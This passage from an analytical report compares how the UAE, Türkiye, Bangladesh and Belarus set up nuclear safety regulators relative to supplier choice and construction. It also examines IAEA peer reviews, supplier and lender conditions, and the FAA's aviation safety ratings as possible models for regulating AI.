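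The 2016 presentation puts FANR's annual budget at about A$100 million, then worth about US$75 million, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the plant's price. The government paid for FANR at first. In 2011 the board approved a plan to raise most of the budget from licence fees, and by 2016 ENEC was paying 90 per cent of those fees. Since Barakah sold no electricity before 2020, ENEC was paying them out of money raised for the project. A regulator that depends on one large payer may hesitate to offend it. FANR has some protection because the Cabinet approves the fees and ENEC cannot legally operate without a licence, but this protection depends on the Cabinet's willingness to support the regulator against a state company.

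### Borrowing Korea's safety reviews

FANR saved most of its effort by using a reference plant. KEPCO was building reactors of the same design at Shin-Kori in Korea, and the Korean authorities had issued a construction permit for units 3 and 4 in 2008 (UAE Government, 2012). The design, the APR1400, descends from an American design that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had certified.

The method began with the application. ENEC based its 9,000-page application on the safety report for Shin-Kori and marked where the plant at Barakah would be the same and where it would differ. For the parts that were the same, FANR read the Korean regulator's evaluation and decided whether it was a good enough basis for accepting the design under UAE rules. Viktorsson (2012), in *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE*, listed four situations in which FANR did its own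 review instead:

- the Korean assessment could not show that the plant met UAE requirements;
- the design for Barakah differed from the one Korea had approved;
- the matter depended on features of the site that were particular to the UAE;
- operators somewhere had learned something relevant since Korea gave its approval.

The site was a major topic because FANR could not judge from Korea's evaluation whether Barakah was suitable for a reactor, and it asked the IAEA for a separate mission on the site. The Fukushima accident in March 2011, ten weeks after ENEC applied, is the clearest example of new experience. In July FANR told ENEC to reassess the plant along the lines of the "stress tests" that European regulators were then applying to their reactors. ENEC delivered its report in December and committed to waterproof doors, longer-lasting batteries, stronger emergency power supplies and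 connections for pumping in water from outside. Many of these changes resembled those planned for the Korean plant, but FANR itself had ordered the assessment, and it included the follow-up in the construction licence.

Korea's regulators translated their evaluations, held workshops on their findings, answered FANR's questions through an online system and helped with inspections of manufacturers. Viktorsson insisted that FANR could not delegate its responsibility to another regulator, and the list of exceptions shows that FANR had thought about where Korean approval would not be enough. But FANR accepted the other parts of the Korean review and concentrated its people on the differences. This made it less likely than a full review to find any fault that the Korean reviewers had missed in the standard design.

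The reference plant was also unfinished. When FANR approved the construction of units 1 and 2, no APR1400 had operated anywhere, so FANR could learn from Korea's calculations and construction but had no operating record to study. FANR's method depended on a foreign regulator that had already reviewed the design and was willing to share its work. An AI regulator could use this method only if another state had examined the same model, or a very similar one, and was willing to share its review.

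### A finished reactor without a licence

ENEC planned to load fuel into unit 1 in August 2017. In May 2017 it put off the start until 2018, citing the need for international assessments and more proficient staff. The builders finished the unit in March 2018, and fuel loading was planned for that May, but the operator announced a further delay, to between the end of 2019 and early 2020. FANR issued the licence on 17 February 2020, after the finished unit had stood idle for some 23 months. The unit was worth about $6 billion, based on a quarter of the price of the whole plant.

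The main cause of the delay was the organisation that was to run the reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *Completed Barakah 1 awaits permission to load fuel*, ENEC applied for the operating licence in March 2015 and a year later created Nawah Energy Company, a joint venture with KEPCO, to take over as operator. FANR therefore had to assess a company that did not exist when ENEC applied. Nawah's *Next phase of preparations for Barakah* (2018) attributes the delay to the time its operators needed to complete their preparations and obtain FANR's approvals. TahawulTech reported that Viktorsson, by then FANR's director general, said the reactor was almost technically ready but he could not yet license Nawah.

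Preparing the reactor operators took the longest. FANR must certify them, and it certified Nawah's first 15 in 2019, after a three-year training programme that took some of them to South Africa, South Korea and the United States. According to the energy newsletter MEES, FANR could not license Nawah until its operators had spent enough time observing the first APR1400 in Korea, which had started late. Having a reference plant had sped up FANR's review of the design, but it also meant that delays in Korea delayed the UAE.

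FANR may have found problems beyond a shortage of trained operators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FANR identified over 400 adverse findings in Nawah's review of its own readiness, covering technical, organisational and management problems, but gives no source for that number. FANR plausibly pressed Nawah hard, since the IAEA's 2018 mission praised FANR for requesting a report on operational readiness, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*. The mission also made ten recommendations, some of them about work the operator still had to finish.

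FANR never publicly refused a licence, and the operator, Nawah, announced the postponements itself. A careful operator that chose to wait would have produced the same dates. But Nawah could not load fuel without FANR's licence, and FANR set and checked the requirements that Nawah was struggling to meet. In March 2019, a year after the builders had finished, Viktorsson was still telling reporters that FANR was "not yet ready to issue the operating licence", according to World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*. Before issuing the licence, FANR carried out more than 185 inspections and made about 2,000 requests for further information. The delay is good evidence that FANR could make a state project wait, but weaker evidence of what it would have done if the country's rulers had insisted on starting.

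Waiting was also easier for the UAE than it would be for most newcomers. According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gas-fired plants supplied 98 per cent of the country's energy at the time, so leaving unit 1 idle caused no power cuts. The government could afford the delay, and it had promoted the programme abroad as a model of caution. A poorer state with power cuts and a large foreign loan to repay would have far stronger reasons to press its regulator for a licence.

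### One government on both sides

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed founded both the regulator, FANR, as President of the UAE, and the operator, as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, three months apart. The Cabinet appoints FANR's board for renewable three-year terms, and the chairman reports every year to the Minister of Presidential Affairs. In The National's 2009 article *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power*, Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, a political scientist at UAE University, doubted that the new authority would escape the conflicts of interest he saw "at all levels of the Government". Justin Dargin, an energy specialist at the Dubai School of Government, was more hopeful. He argued that American and European observers would be watching every step, and that the country's leaders wanted to set their programme apart from Iran's.

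By law, FANR's board members may not take part in any activity it regulates, and only the Cabinet can remove them, for reasons set out in the law. FANR belongs to no ministry, and the minister who receives its annual report is not responsible for energy policy. These safeguards separate FANR from ENEC better than from the government, which wants the plant. Hamad Al Kaabi, a member of the board since its early days, has also been the UAE's ambassador to the IAEA. On the day FANR licensed unit 1, Al Kaabi, then its deputy chairman, told The National that the fuel was cheap and that the price of the electricity would be predictable for 60 years. He was still deputy chairman in June 2026. None of this breaks the law's ban on taking part in regulated activities, but FANR would look more separate from the promoters of nuclear power if it left the economic case to ENEC.

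The IAEA's reviewers examined FANR's independence in December 2011 and called it "high and satisfactory". They studied the law, interviewed people at both FANR and ENEC, and compared FANR with regulators elsewhere. They also asked FANR's managers whether they would put safety first even if that delayed the programme. The managers gave evidence that they were acting independently of the schedule, and a board representative agreed. The reviewers' judgement is useful because they were experienced regulators, but it relies largely on testimony from the people whose independence was in question, and FANR had not yet decided whether to license a reactor. The UAE had also invited the mission, and one of the 13 outside experts came from Korea, the vendor's country. The long wait for the operating licence is stronger evidence of independence, because FANR was then deciding on a finished plant.

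The team returned in early 2015 under the same leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, the head of Australia's radiation safety agency. In three years the UAE had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings, according to the IAEA (2015). Some of what remained was the government's responsibility. In 2011 the reviewers had urged it to complete a national policy on radioactive waste "in the shortest timeframe", and in 2015 they were still asking for one. The government had also not finished the system of administrative fines that would give FANR stronger powers of enforcement, although construction had been under way for two and a half years. FANR could suspend or revoke a licence throughout that time, but stopping a project is a heavy penalty for a minor breach, and a regulator with few lighter penalties may leave minor breaches unpunished.

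The government and the IAEA disagreed about appeals. In its 2010 report, the government cited FANR's decisions being "not subject to any external review" as a sign of independence. The IAEA's reviewers considered this a gap in 2011 and suggested that the UAE let a body outside FANR hear appeals from licence holders and other interested parties. An outside body could give ENEC a way to get unwelcome decisions overturned, especially if the government appointed its members. But without one, ENEC could appeal only to the board that had turned it down, and the reviewers found no way for a member of the public to challenge a licence that FANR had granted too easily.

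## Programmes whose regulator came late

The UAE founded its regulator three months before it chose a supplier. Türkiye committed to a Russian plant in May 2010 and founded a separate regulator in July 2018, three months after work on the first reactor began. Bangladesh also chose Russia before it had a regulator, but it founded one before signing the main contract. Belarus founded its regulator years before it had a supplier, so it is a test of whether starting early is enough.

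### Türkiye's first regulator

Until 2018 the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority (TAEK) regulated nuclear safety, did nuclear research and promoted nuclear energy. It also operated some facilities that needed regulating, according to Nuclear Business Platform's *IAEA Endorses Türkiye Nuclear Regulatory Practices*, so it regulated its own work there.

TAEK had more experience than most newcomers' regulators. Its predecessor had licensed the site at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast, in 1976, for a plant that Türkiye never built. Between 2008 and 2010 TAEK issued 12 new or updated safety regulations. When the government invited bids in 2008, TAEK published criteria for investors and checked the only bid against them, according to the IAEA's *Türkiye* (2022). The regulator had some say before the state chose a plant. But the state electricity trader cancelled that competition in November 2009,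 and the government began direct talks with Russia in February 2010. The two governments reached an agreement on 12 May. The plant would still need Turkish licences, but the agreement settled who would build it and what Türkiye would pay for the electricity.

TAEK then had almost eight years to prepare for the construction licence. In 2012 foreign instructors spent five days teaching 25 to 30 of its staff about inspection and enforcement, emphasising how American regulators supervise construction, IRDP reported. An IAEA team visited in November 2013. It praised the coordination within the government but told Türkiye to strengthen its regulator, according to *Turkey Has Made Important Progress In Nuclear Power Programme, Says IAEA* (Mitev, 2013). Three and a half years after signing the agreement, the country also still had to complete its national policy on nuclear energy, RTTNews reported.

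TAEK reviewed the project in stages before licensing construction. The Russian-owned project company submitted an updated site report in May 2012, and TAEK accepted it 19 months later. The company submitted a second report, on the site's detailed characteristics, in November 2014, and TAEK approved the report's fourth revision in February 2017. The company applied for a construction licence in March 2017, and TAEK granted it on 2 April 2018.

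The next day, the Turkish and Russian presidents launched construction together by video link. Such a ceremony takes time to arrange, so both governments must have expected the licence to arrive in time. TAEK may simply have told them that its review was nearly finished. But a refusal, or even a short delay, would have embarrassed both presidents, and TAEK was also responsible for promoting the technology it was licensing.

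### When the new regulator took over

Sources date the new Nuclear Regulatory Authority (NDK) to 2018, 2019 or 2022, depending on which legal step they count. The government created it by Decree Law 702. The petition against the decree, which the Constitutional Court published with its decision (Anayasa Mahkemesi (2020)), gives its date as 2 July 2018. Mondaq's *Turkish Nuclear Regulatory Authority* dates NDK's founding to 9 July, when the decree was published. A presidential decree of 15 July set out NDK's duties, and a regulation of 25 April 2019 its internal organisation. That regulation may be why the IAEA dates NDK to 2019.

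NDK has existed in law since July 2018. The first clear sign that it was licensing reactors came on 26 August 2019, when it allowed construction of Akkuyu's second unit. TAEK's regulatory staff had moved to NDK, so some of the people who reviewed the second unit had also reviewed the first. The reform took them out of an agency with other aims, but it did not increase their number or expertise.

NDK's legal basis lasted less than four years. The petitioners had argued that the whole decree was unconstitutional, and the court's ruling made a new law necessary. Parliament adopted Law 7381 on 5 March 2022, and the official gazette published it three days later as *Nükleer Düzenleme Kanunu* (Resmî Gazete, 2022). A new presidential decree reinstated NDK at the same time. The law brings all activities involving nuclear energy or radiation under regulatory control, according to the OECD Nuclear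 Energy Agency's English translation, *Nuclear Regulation Law* (2023).

By then NDK had also licensed the third and fourth units, the fourth in October 2021. Türkiye had therefore allowed construction of all four reactors before it had a full law on nuclear regulation, which the IAEA wants a state to pass before it invites bids. But NDK does not seem to have been more lenient than its predecessor, TAEK. It took 17 months to license the fourth unit, while TAEK took 13 months to license the first. The pandemic may account for some of the difference.

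### What the IAEA found in 2022

In September 2022 an IAEA team that included 16 regulators from 15 countries spent 12 days reviewing NDK, Türkiye's nuclear regulator. At the time, Türkiye planned to have its first reactor running by the end of 2023. NDK had filled only 211 of its 381 posts, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Türkiye* (2022). The original plan was for a staff of 319, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey establishes Nuclear Regulation Board with government decree*, and four years later NDK had reached about two thirds of that number.

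The government was paying for 132 students to take nuclear degrees abroad and then work for NDK. The reviewers singled out this programme as a good practice. But even if every student joined, 38 posts would remain empty, and some would not start work for another six years. Graduates also need years of practice before they can lead an inspection. The scholarships would have helped more if the first students had left soon after the 2010 agreement.

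Little more than a year before the first unit was due to start, NDK still had to develop its inspection programme for commissioning and operation. It was also still applying a 1983 decree that provided for site, construction and operating licences, whereas the new law requires a licence for operation and permits for most earlier steps. A transitional clause in the law allowed this, but the reviewers urged NDK to finish the replacement regulation as soon as it could.

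NDK buys much of its technical advice from NUTED, a company it wholly owns. NDK's own staff lead the reviews and make the final decisions, but the reviewers found no fully documented process for judging whether NUTED's work was good enough. NDK had also joined, in 2020, an international system for reporting events at nuclear plants, but it was not yet analysing the reports. Both gaps matter more for a regulator with little experience of its own.

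The reviewers were more satisfied with NDK's independence. By law nobody may give it orders about its decisions, and they judged that the legal system "adequately stipulates" what an independent regulator needs. Their judgement concerns the law, which still leaves the government considerable influence. The president of Türkiye appoints all five members of NDK's board. The Turkish news site Artıgerçek concluded from this in 2018 that he had sole control of the regulator, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Turkish president to control new nuclear regulator*. For three years after leaving NDK, staff may not work for a company they regulated, but an engineer who joins NDK from the operator faces no fixed waiting period before inspecting it.

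NDK is also linked to the Ministry of Energy and Natural Resources, which promotes nuclear power. Every Turkish regulator needs a ministry to represent it in parliament, and the ministry has no authority over NDK's decisions. The review team discussed this arrangement at NDK's request. Some reviewers saw an advantage, because an energy ministry understands when a nuclear programme needs a regulator and may secure funding sooner. Others pointed out that a regulator may struggle to raise a safety concern with the government through the ministry that wants the plant.

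The IAEA warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive, and NDK had identified several of these weaknesses itself before the team came. The timing of the weaknesses matters more than their number. An experienced regulator can manage with an unfinished training plan or inspection manual, but NDK had four reactors under construction and expected to license one of them for operation within about 15 months.

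### Russian rules and a Russian owner

NDK regulates Akkuyu under its own regulations, those it inherited from TAEK, and the requirements of Russia, the vendor country. The Russian requirements fill gaps in the Turkish ones, but the IAEA's reviewers noted that they are not binding under Turkish law. NDK might therefore be unable to penalise the operator for breaking a Russian rule that has no Turkish counterpart. It was still trying to solve this problem more than four years after construction began.

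The reference plant is Novovoronezh II in Russia, whose first reactor of this type started supplying electricity in 2016. TAEK and NDK therefore had an operating record to study, which the UAE's regulator lacked when it approved construction at Barakah. The reviewers commended NDK for using foreign regulatory documents to focus on areas that had caused trouble before.

NDK has also borrowed working methods from Rostekhnadzor, the Russian regulator. According to ПРАЙМ's *Турецкий регулятор адаптировался под новые условия работы АЭС "Аккую"* (2026), the head of NDK's nuclear installations department told RIA Novosti, a Russian news agency, that Turkish officials sometimes heard how Rostekhnadzor did something and adopted the method if it suited Turkish law. On some points, the official said, the operator had to change its approach instead. This is close to what the IAEA recommends, though the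 official was speaking at an event organised by Rosatom, the plant's builder.

Rosatom is building Akkuyu under a build-own-operate contract. Russia finances the plant, and the Russian side must always hold at least 51 per cent of the company that owns it. Türkiye buys 70 per cent of the electricity from the first two units and 30 per cent from the other two for 15 years, at an average of 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. In 2013, RTTNews quoted an argument that this model solves a newcomer's problems with both financing and finding an experienced operator.

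In one way, the contract makes it easier for NDK to say no. If the reactor sat idle, Rosatom would lose money, but the Turkish treasury would have no construction loan to repay. However, the Russian state owns both the builder and the operator, and its regulator approved the reference plant, so NDK needs advice on the design from outside Russia. It has cooperation agreements with several regulators, including those of Finland, Hungary and Czechia, which all know Russian reactors. How much NDK consults these regulators matters more than how many agreements it has signed.

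### Where Akkuyu stands

Under the 2010 agreement, the first unit was to start within seven years of receiving its construction permits, that is, by 2025. The fuel arrived in April 2023, and NDK allowed commissioning work to begin that December. In June 2026 Rosatom planned to run the main tests in July and load fuel in the autumn, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP's Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). By September the aim was to obtain a licence and begin the launch before the end of the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 set for next stage of pre-commissioning activities* (2026).

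In mid-November the operator was testing the reactor with dummy fuel, heating the cooling water to 285°C under high pressure. After the tests NDK will inspect the unit and decide whether the operator can load real fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026). On 27 November Alexander Novak, a Russian deputy prime minister, said he expected commissioning to begin in December, according to Sputnik's *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026).

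NDK had given permission for commissioning work almost three years earlier, so a lack of that permission did not delay the tests. The decision on fuel will be a harder test of the regulator, because it will be NDK's first ruling on a finished power reactor and Rosatom has publicly promised a launch this year.

### Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote and regulate nuclear energy. Parliament separated the two tasks in the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Act of 2012, and the new regulatory authority, BAERA, came into being in February 2013. Two years earlier, Rosatom had agreed to build two reactors for the commission at Rooppur. BAERA came too late to influence the choice of supplier, but it had nearly three years to prepare before the main contract of December 2015.

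The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees both BAERA and the commission. The IAEA team in Ankara discussed such arrangements in its members' own countries and reported that regulators under the same ministry as the operator tend not to carry out their decisions fully independently. It said states should avoid this arrangement if they can. The IAEA names no country in that passage, but the description fits Bangladesh.

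BAERA has authorised the first reactor's start-up in stages. The fuel reached the site in October 2023, and BAERA granted the operating licence two and a half years later. In July 2026 it began a final inspection before the first chain reaction, according to The Daily Star's *Rooppur nuclear plant set for 'criticality' stage ahead of power generation* (2026). It gave its approval in October, three days before the reactor reached criticality, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 achieves criticality* (2026). The unit needed another clearance to raise its power and had received it by 29 October, according to *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup* (2026). World Nuclear News reports that ten months of trial operation are to follow before regular supply.

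These are the hold points that the IAEA asks for, and BAERA used them even though it was founded after the deal with Rosatom. It is less certain how freely BAERA could have refused approval, because Russia lent Bangladesh most of the cost of the plant.

### Belarus

Belarus created its regulator, Gosatomnadzor, under a presidential decree of November 2007, two months before its Security Council formally decided to build a plant. A law on the use of atomic energy followed in July 2008. Belarus signed an agreement with Russia in March 2011 and the general contract in July 2012. Builders poured the first concrete in November 2013. Judging by these dates, Belarus followed the IAEA's sequence more closely than the UAE did.

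Gosatomnadzor is a department of the Ministry for Emergency Situations, so it is separate from the Energy Ministry, which was responsible for the project. But it still answers to a minister in a government that had staked a great deal on the plant. The IAEA did not send a regulatory review team until October 2016, nearly three years into construction.

Three months before that visit, the vessel for the first reactor slipped while workers were moving it. Officials confirmed the accident only after a local opposition politician had made it public. Rosatom maintained that the vessel was undamaged but agreed to replace it when the Energy Ministry, which was in charge of the project, publicly asked. Replacing the vessel was cautious, but judging whether it was safe is a regulator's job. Belarus had founded its regulator early, yet the public could not see it acting on its own.

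### The four programmes compared

The table gives dates only for separate regulators, so it leaves out TAEK and the Bangladeshi commission, which regulated nuclear safety alongside their other work.

| | UAE | Belarus | Bangladesh | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator founded | September 2009 | November 2007 | February 2013 | July 2018 |
| Supplier settled | December 2009 | March 2011 | February 2011 | May 2010 |
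| Main contract | December 2009 (award) | July 2012 | December 2015 | 2010 agreement |
| Construction of first unit began | July 2012 | November 2013 | November 2017 | April 2018 |
| Fuel loading began | early 2020 | August 2020 | spring 2026 | not by end of November 2026 |
| First unit joined the grid | August 2020 | November 2020 | November 2026 | not by end of November 2026 |
| Regulator's start relative to choice of supplier | 3 months before | 3 years 4 months before | 2 years after | 8 years 2 months after |
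| Regulator's start relative to construction | 2 years 10 months before | 6 years before | 4 years 9 months before | 3 months after |

Belarus had the longest-established regulator when construction began, and it finished fastest, in seven years. The UAE took just over eight years and Bangladesh nine, while Türkiye is still unfinished after more than eight and a half. This seems to support the IAEA's order only weakly, because Bangladesh had given its regulator more time before construction than the UAE and still took longer. All four projects overlapped with the pandemic, and Bangladesh and Türkiye were still building their first units when the full-scale war in Ukraine brought new sanctions on Russia in 2022.

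Delay is also a poor measure of a regulator's quality, because a regulator can slow a project either by arriving late with no rules ready or by enforcing good ones. Only the details of each case show which happened. The UAE's first reactor stood finished for almost two years because its operator was not ready, and a weaker regulator might have let it start.

The evidence on institutional weakness is better. When the IAEA's team arrived in Ankara, NDK was still writing rules, filling posts and preparing inspections, work that the Milestones approach places before the contract or early in construction. Its late founding and the court case plausibly contributed to that backlog. But a government that neglects its regulator may both found it late and underfund it, in which case founding it earlier would not have helped much. The UAE could afford to hire experienced foreigners, as few other newcomers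 could, so its better record may be due as much to money as to setting up its regulator first.

### Why accident rates cannot settle the question

None of the four states has had a serious reactor accident, but they have run reactors too briefly for this to mean much. By early December 2026, the four reactors in the UAE and the two in Belarus had been connected to the grid for a total of about 28 reactor-years. Worldwide, five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years.

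Suppose that a badly sequenced programme made such an accident ten times as likely, or one in every 400 reactor-years. If accidents occur at random, the chance of seeing none in 28 reactor-years would still be

e^(−28/400) ≈ 0.93

or 93 per cent. The six reactors would have to run for about 200 years without an accident before anyone could rule out a tenfold risk with 95 per cent confidence. And all 28 reactor-years come from the two countries that founded their regulators before they settled on a supplier. Bangladesh has only just begun to produce electricity, and Türkiye has not started.

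Smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns or failed safety equipment, are more common, so countries could be compared on them sooner. But a weak regulator discovers fewer of them, so its country could have fewer on record than a country with a strong regulator. A fair comparison would need outside inspectors who applied the same standards everywhere.

Older programmes have longer operating records but do not isolate the effect of setting up the regulator before the reactor. Japan's parliamentary investigation into the Fukushima accident blamed collusion between the operator, the government and the regulators, one of which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. This is strong evidence for independence but weak evidence about order, because Japan had been regulating reactors for decades. The United States had dozens of power reactors in operation before it decided in 1974 to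 separate promotion from regulation, but its early regulators worked alongside the people who had invented the technology. A newcomer that buys a foreign design and starts building its regulator late has no such experts to draw on.

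## What gives the nuclear rule its force

The IAEA cannot stop a newcomer that signs a contract before its regulator is ready, and the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety can only question it afterwards. But a newcomer usually wants a good review, a reactor, a loan or insurance from outsiders, any of whom could insist on a competent regulator first. Most ask for less, or ask after the government has settled on a supplier. Civil aviation has a stronger rule, under which a state's airlines can lose some of their access to the United States if its aviation regulator is weak.

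### Peer review by invitation

The IAEA sends newcomers two main kinds of peer review mission. An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) covers all 19 issues in the Milestones guide, so the regulator is only one of its subjects. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines the regulator and the government's duties towards it in more depth, and compares both with the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA sends either mission only if the state asks for it, but the European Union requires its members, including Estonia and Poland, to invite foreign experts to review their regulators at least once every ten years.

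Before an INIR mission, the state evaluates itself using a published method and writes a report. A team of IAEA staff and foreign experts then checks that report against documents and interviews. A state can invite a team in each of the three phases. Between 2009 and August 2025, the IAEA carried out 39 INIR missions in 25 states, some of them follow-ups, according to Haddad.

The teams make recommendations and suggestions but do not pass or fail a state. After an INIR mission, the IAEA draws up a work plan to help the state close the gaps, then checks its progress in follow-up reviews. A state with a weak regulator gets more help but no penalty. The IAEA publishes the reports unless the state objects, so a government can keep a critical report private.

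One argument for this leniency is that reviewers depend on officials to admit problems, and officials would admit fewer if a bad report could block their country's reactor. The UAE acted on most of its reviewers' findings without any threat of punishment, but a government that cares less about its reputation has less reason to do so.

A Phase 2 mission would be most useful just before a state chooses a supplier, but none of the four newcomers furthest ahead had one before making that choice.

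| | Supplier settled | INIR mission covering Phase 2 | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | December 2009 | January 2011 | 13 months |
| Bangladesh | February 2011 | November 2011 | 9 months |
| Belarus | March 2011 | June 2012 | 15 months |
| Türkiye | May 2010 | November 2013 | 3 years 6 months |

The IAEA ran its first INIR missions only in 2009, so the UAE had little chance to host one earlier. The missions to Bangladesh and Belarus covered Phases 1 and 2 together, so the reviewers were partly judging whether each government was ready for a decision it had already made. Both missions came before the main contract, but in Belarus by only about a month.

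The IAEA also has an interest in seeing programmes go ahead. Its statute tells it to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy does for the world's peace, health and prosperity. Its Department of Nuclear Energy helps states start nuclear programmes and also runs the INIR missions. A national regulator that combined these two tasks would fail the IAEA's test of effective independence. IRRS missions are less exposed to this conflict because a separate department for safety and security runs them.

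Suppliers and lenders could make the reviews matter more. In the Milestones guide, the IAEA suggests that suppliers might use its criteria to assess a country's progress, and that a good assessment could raise confidence in the country's ability to regulate a plant. If suppliers refused to sign contracts without a good assessment, a newcomer could hardly avoid inviting a review mission.

### What suppliers ask for

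Supplier states already attach strict conditions to nuclear exports, but mainly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In May 2009 the United States and the UAE signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. American law requires such an agreement before companies may export reactors, major reactor components or nuclear fuel. The agreement also mattered to KEPCO, because the Korean design contained American technology and parts.

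The agreement turned the UAE's earlier promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel into a legal obligation. The UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, before the United States would license exports of nuclear material or equipment. If the UAE broke the ban on enrichment and reprocessing, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied.

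The agreement is much milder on safety. It allows the two countries to cooperate on it and requires them to consult about environmental effects and related health and safety issues, but it does not make trade depend on a working safety regulator. The two governments signed the agreement four months before the UAE founded FANR, and it took effect on 17 December 2009, ten days before ENEC chose KEPCO.

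The United States therefore required non-proliferation commitments before trade, but it did not require a safety regulator to be in place first. One likely reason is that a weapons programme abroad could threaten the United States, whereas a reactor accident in the Gulf would mostly harm the Gulf.

The nearest thing to a safety condition is a voluntary code, the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct. The leading reactor builders announced it in 2011, after talks organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Under the code, a vendor should satisfy itself before signing a contract that the customer's country has the necessary laws and regulatory institutions, or will have them in good time, so a credible plan can be enough. The vendor makes this judgment while hoping to sell to the country, and the code sets no penalty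 for judging too leniently.

Vendors have some reason to be careful, since an accident at one plant would hurt sales of the same design everywhere. But they rarely have to compensate victims, because the international conventions on nuclear liability make the operator alone liable for the damage, normally even when a design fault caused the accident.

### Lenders and insurers

Banks and investors have reason to care about the regulator, because a badly run project may never repay them. The IAEA says financial institutions consider whether the operator and regulator are competent, along with political stability, public support, protection of foreign investment and the ability to manage large construction projects. It tells governments that a regulator with secure funding will make their country more attractive to lenders.

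However, lenders and the public want slightly different things from a regulator. The IAEA counts regulatory delays among the financial risks of a nuclear plant. Lenders want competent officials who decide on time, but they may be less keen on a regulator that withholds a licence from a finished reactor, as FANR did at Barakah.

Government guarantees further weaken the lender's interest in the plant. If a state promises to repay the loan whatever happens to the plant, the lender mainly needs to know whether the state can pay. Export credit typically makes up a large part of the debt, and it comes from public agencies that exist to help their own country's companies sell abroad. According to the IAEA, public lenders may also tolerate more risk than private ones.

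Lenders may also make their decisions too late to uphold the IAEA's sequence. Investors sometimes commit their money only after the contract is signed, when they know the final cost and schedule. They can still refuse to fund construction under a weak regulator, but by then the state has committed to a design.

The World Bank could set a condition earlier, since it advises and lends to many of the countries now considering nuclear power. It last financed a nuclear plant in 1959, in Italy, and for years refused to fund any more, but in June 2025 its board agreed to end that refusal. Its president, Ajay Banga, told staff that the bank would support efforts to extend the lives of existing reactors, improve electricity grids and develop small modular reactors. It would also work with the IAEA to become better at advising governments on safety, safeguards and regulation.

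The announcement made regulation a subject for advice, not a condition for borrowing. Existing reactors already have regulators, so the bank can begin with those reactors without deciding what it would require of a newcomer. If a newcomer applies for a loan, the bank could insist on a competent regulator before the contract, and it would have less to lose from a refusal than a lender from the vendor's country.

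Insurers get involved even later. The IAEA wants the operator to have insurance against a nuclear accident before the fuel travels to the site, near the end of construction. An insurer has some power over the operator because refusing cover could hold up the fuel. But many countries cap the operator's liability, which limits what the insurer could lose, and a government can provide the cover itself if private insurers will not.

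### When one supplier provides everything

A lender or vendor can influence a newcomer only if it is willing to walk away from the deal. A single foreign state that builds the reactor, lends the money and helps to run the plant is less likely to be willing, because it wants to make the sale that it should scrutinize as a lender.

Russia combines these roles more than any other supplier. At Rooppur, it lent about 90 per cent of the contract price and supplies the fuel as well as the reactors. At Akkuyu, it also owns most of the operating company. Korea combined fewer roles in the UAE, through KEPCO's share in Nawah. The IAEA treats such partnerships as an ordinary way for a country to raise less money itself, and notes that they tend to be negotiated directly instead of put out to competitive bids. A newcomer that negotiates with one supplier loses the chance to have rival bidders question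 its preparations.

A builder that will own the plant for decades has more reason to build it well than one that leaves after finishing it. A serious accident at Akkuyu would destroy Rosatom's property and damage its export business. This gives Rosatom a strong interest in a safe reactor, but a weaker one in a strong Turkish regulator, which could delay the start or order expensive changes. Rosatom may well trust its own engineers and the Russian regulator more than the Turkish one.

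Under any partnership, the newcomer is still responsible for funding its own regulator and emergency preparations. These may be among the few large tasks the foreign partner does not take on. A government that has bought nearly everything else as a package can easily leave them until last.

### How aviation rates regulators

Aviation also relies on national regulators. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state oversees its own airlines and recognises other states' certificates as long as they meet minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Since 1999 ICAO has carried out mandatory audits of its members' oversight, whereas the IAEA has to wait for an invitation. ICAO publishes results for each state and alerts other states to serious concerns, but it cannot ground an airline.

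The United States adds the penalty. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or have code-sharing arrangements, under which one airline sells seats on another's flights. The FAA puts countries that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. The programme rates a state's oversight instead of each airline, much like the certification of states that some researchers propose for AI.

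Assessors use a checklist of eight elements, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013). They look at the aviation law, the detailed regulations, the regulator's organisation, the qualifications of its technical staff and the guidance it gives them. They also check how it certifies and inspects airlines and whether it gets safety problems fixed. The FAA may rely on other trustworthy sources instead of doing its own assessment. It publishes the ratings to warn American travellers, according to its 2022 policy statement.

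In its first assessments, in the 1990s, the FAA found that two thirds of the regulators it examined were not meeting their duties under the Chicago Convention. The convention was then about half a century old, so a treaty duty had not been enough to make those regulators competent. This is relevant to nuclear newcomers because their main legal duty to have a regulator also comes from a treaty without penalties.

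By April 2025 most countries on the FAA's list were in Category 1. Some of the improvement may be real, but the list is not representative of the world's regulators. In 2013 the FAA began removing countries if it had little contact with their regulators and their airlines had gone four years without flying to the United States or sharing codes with American airlines.

### Mexico's downgrade

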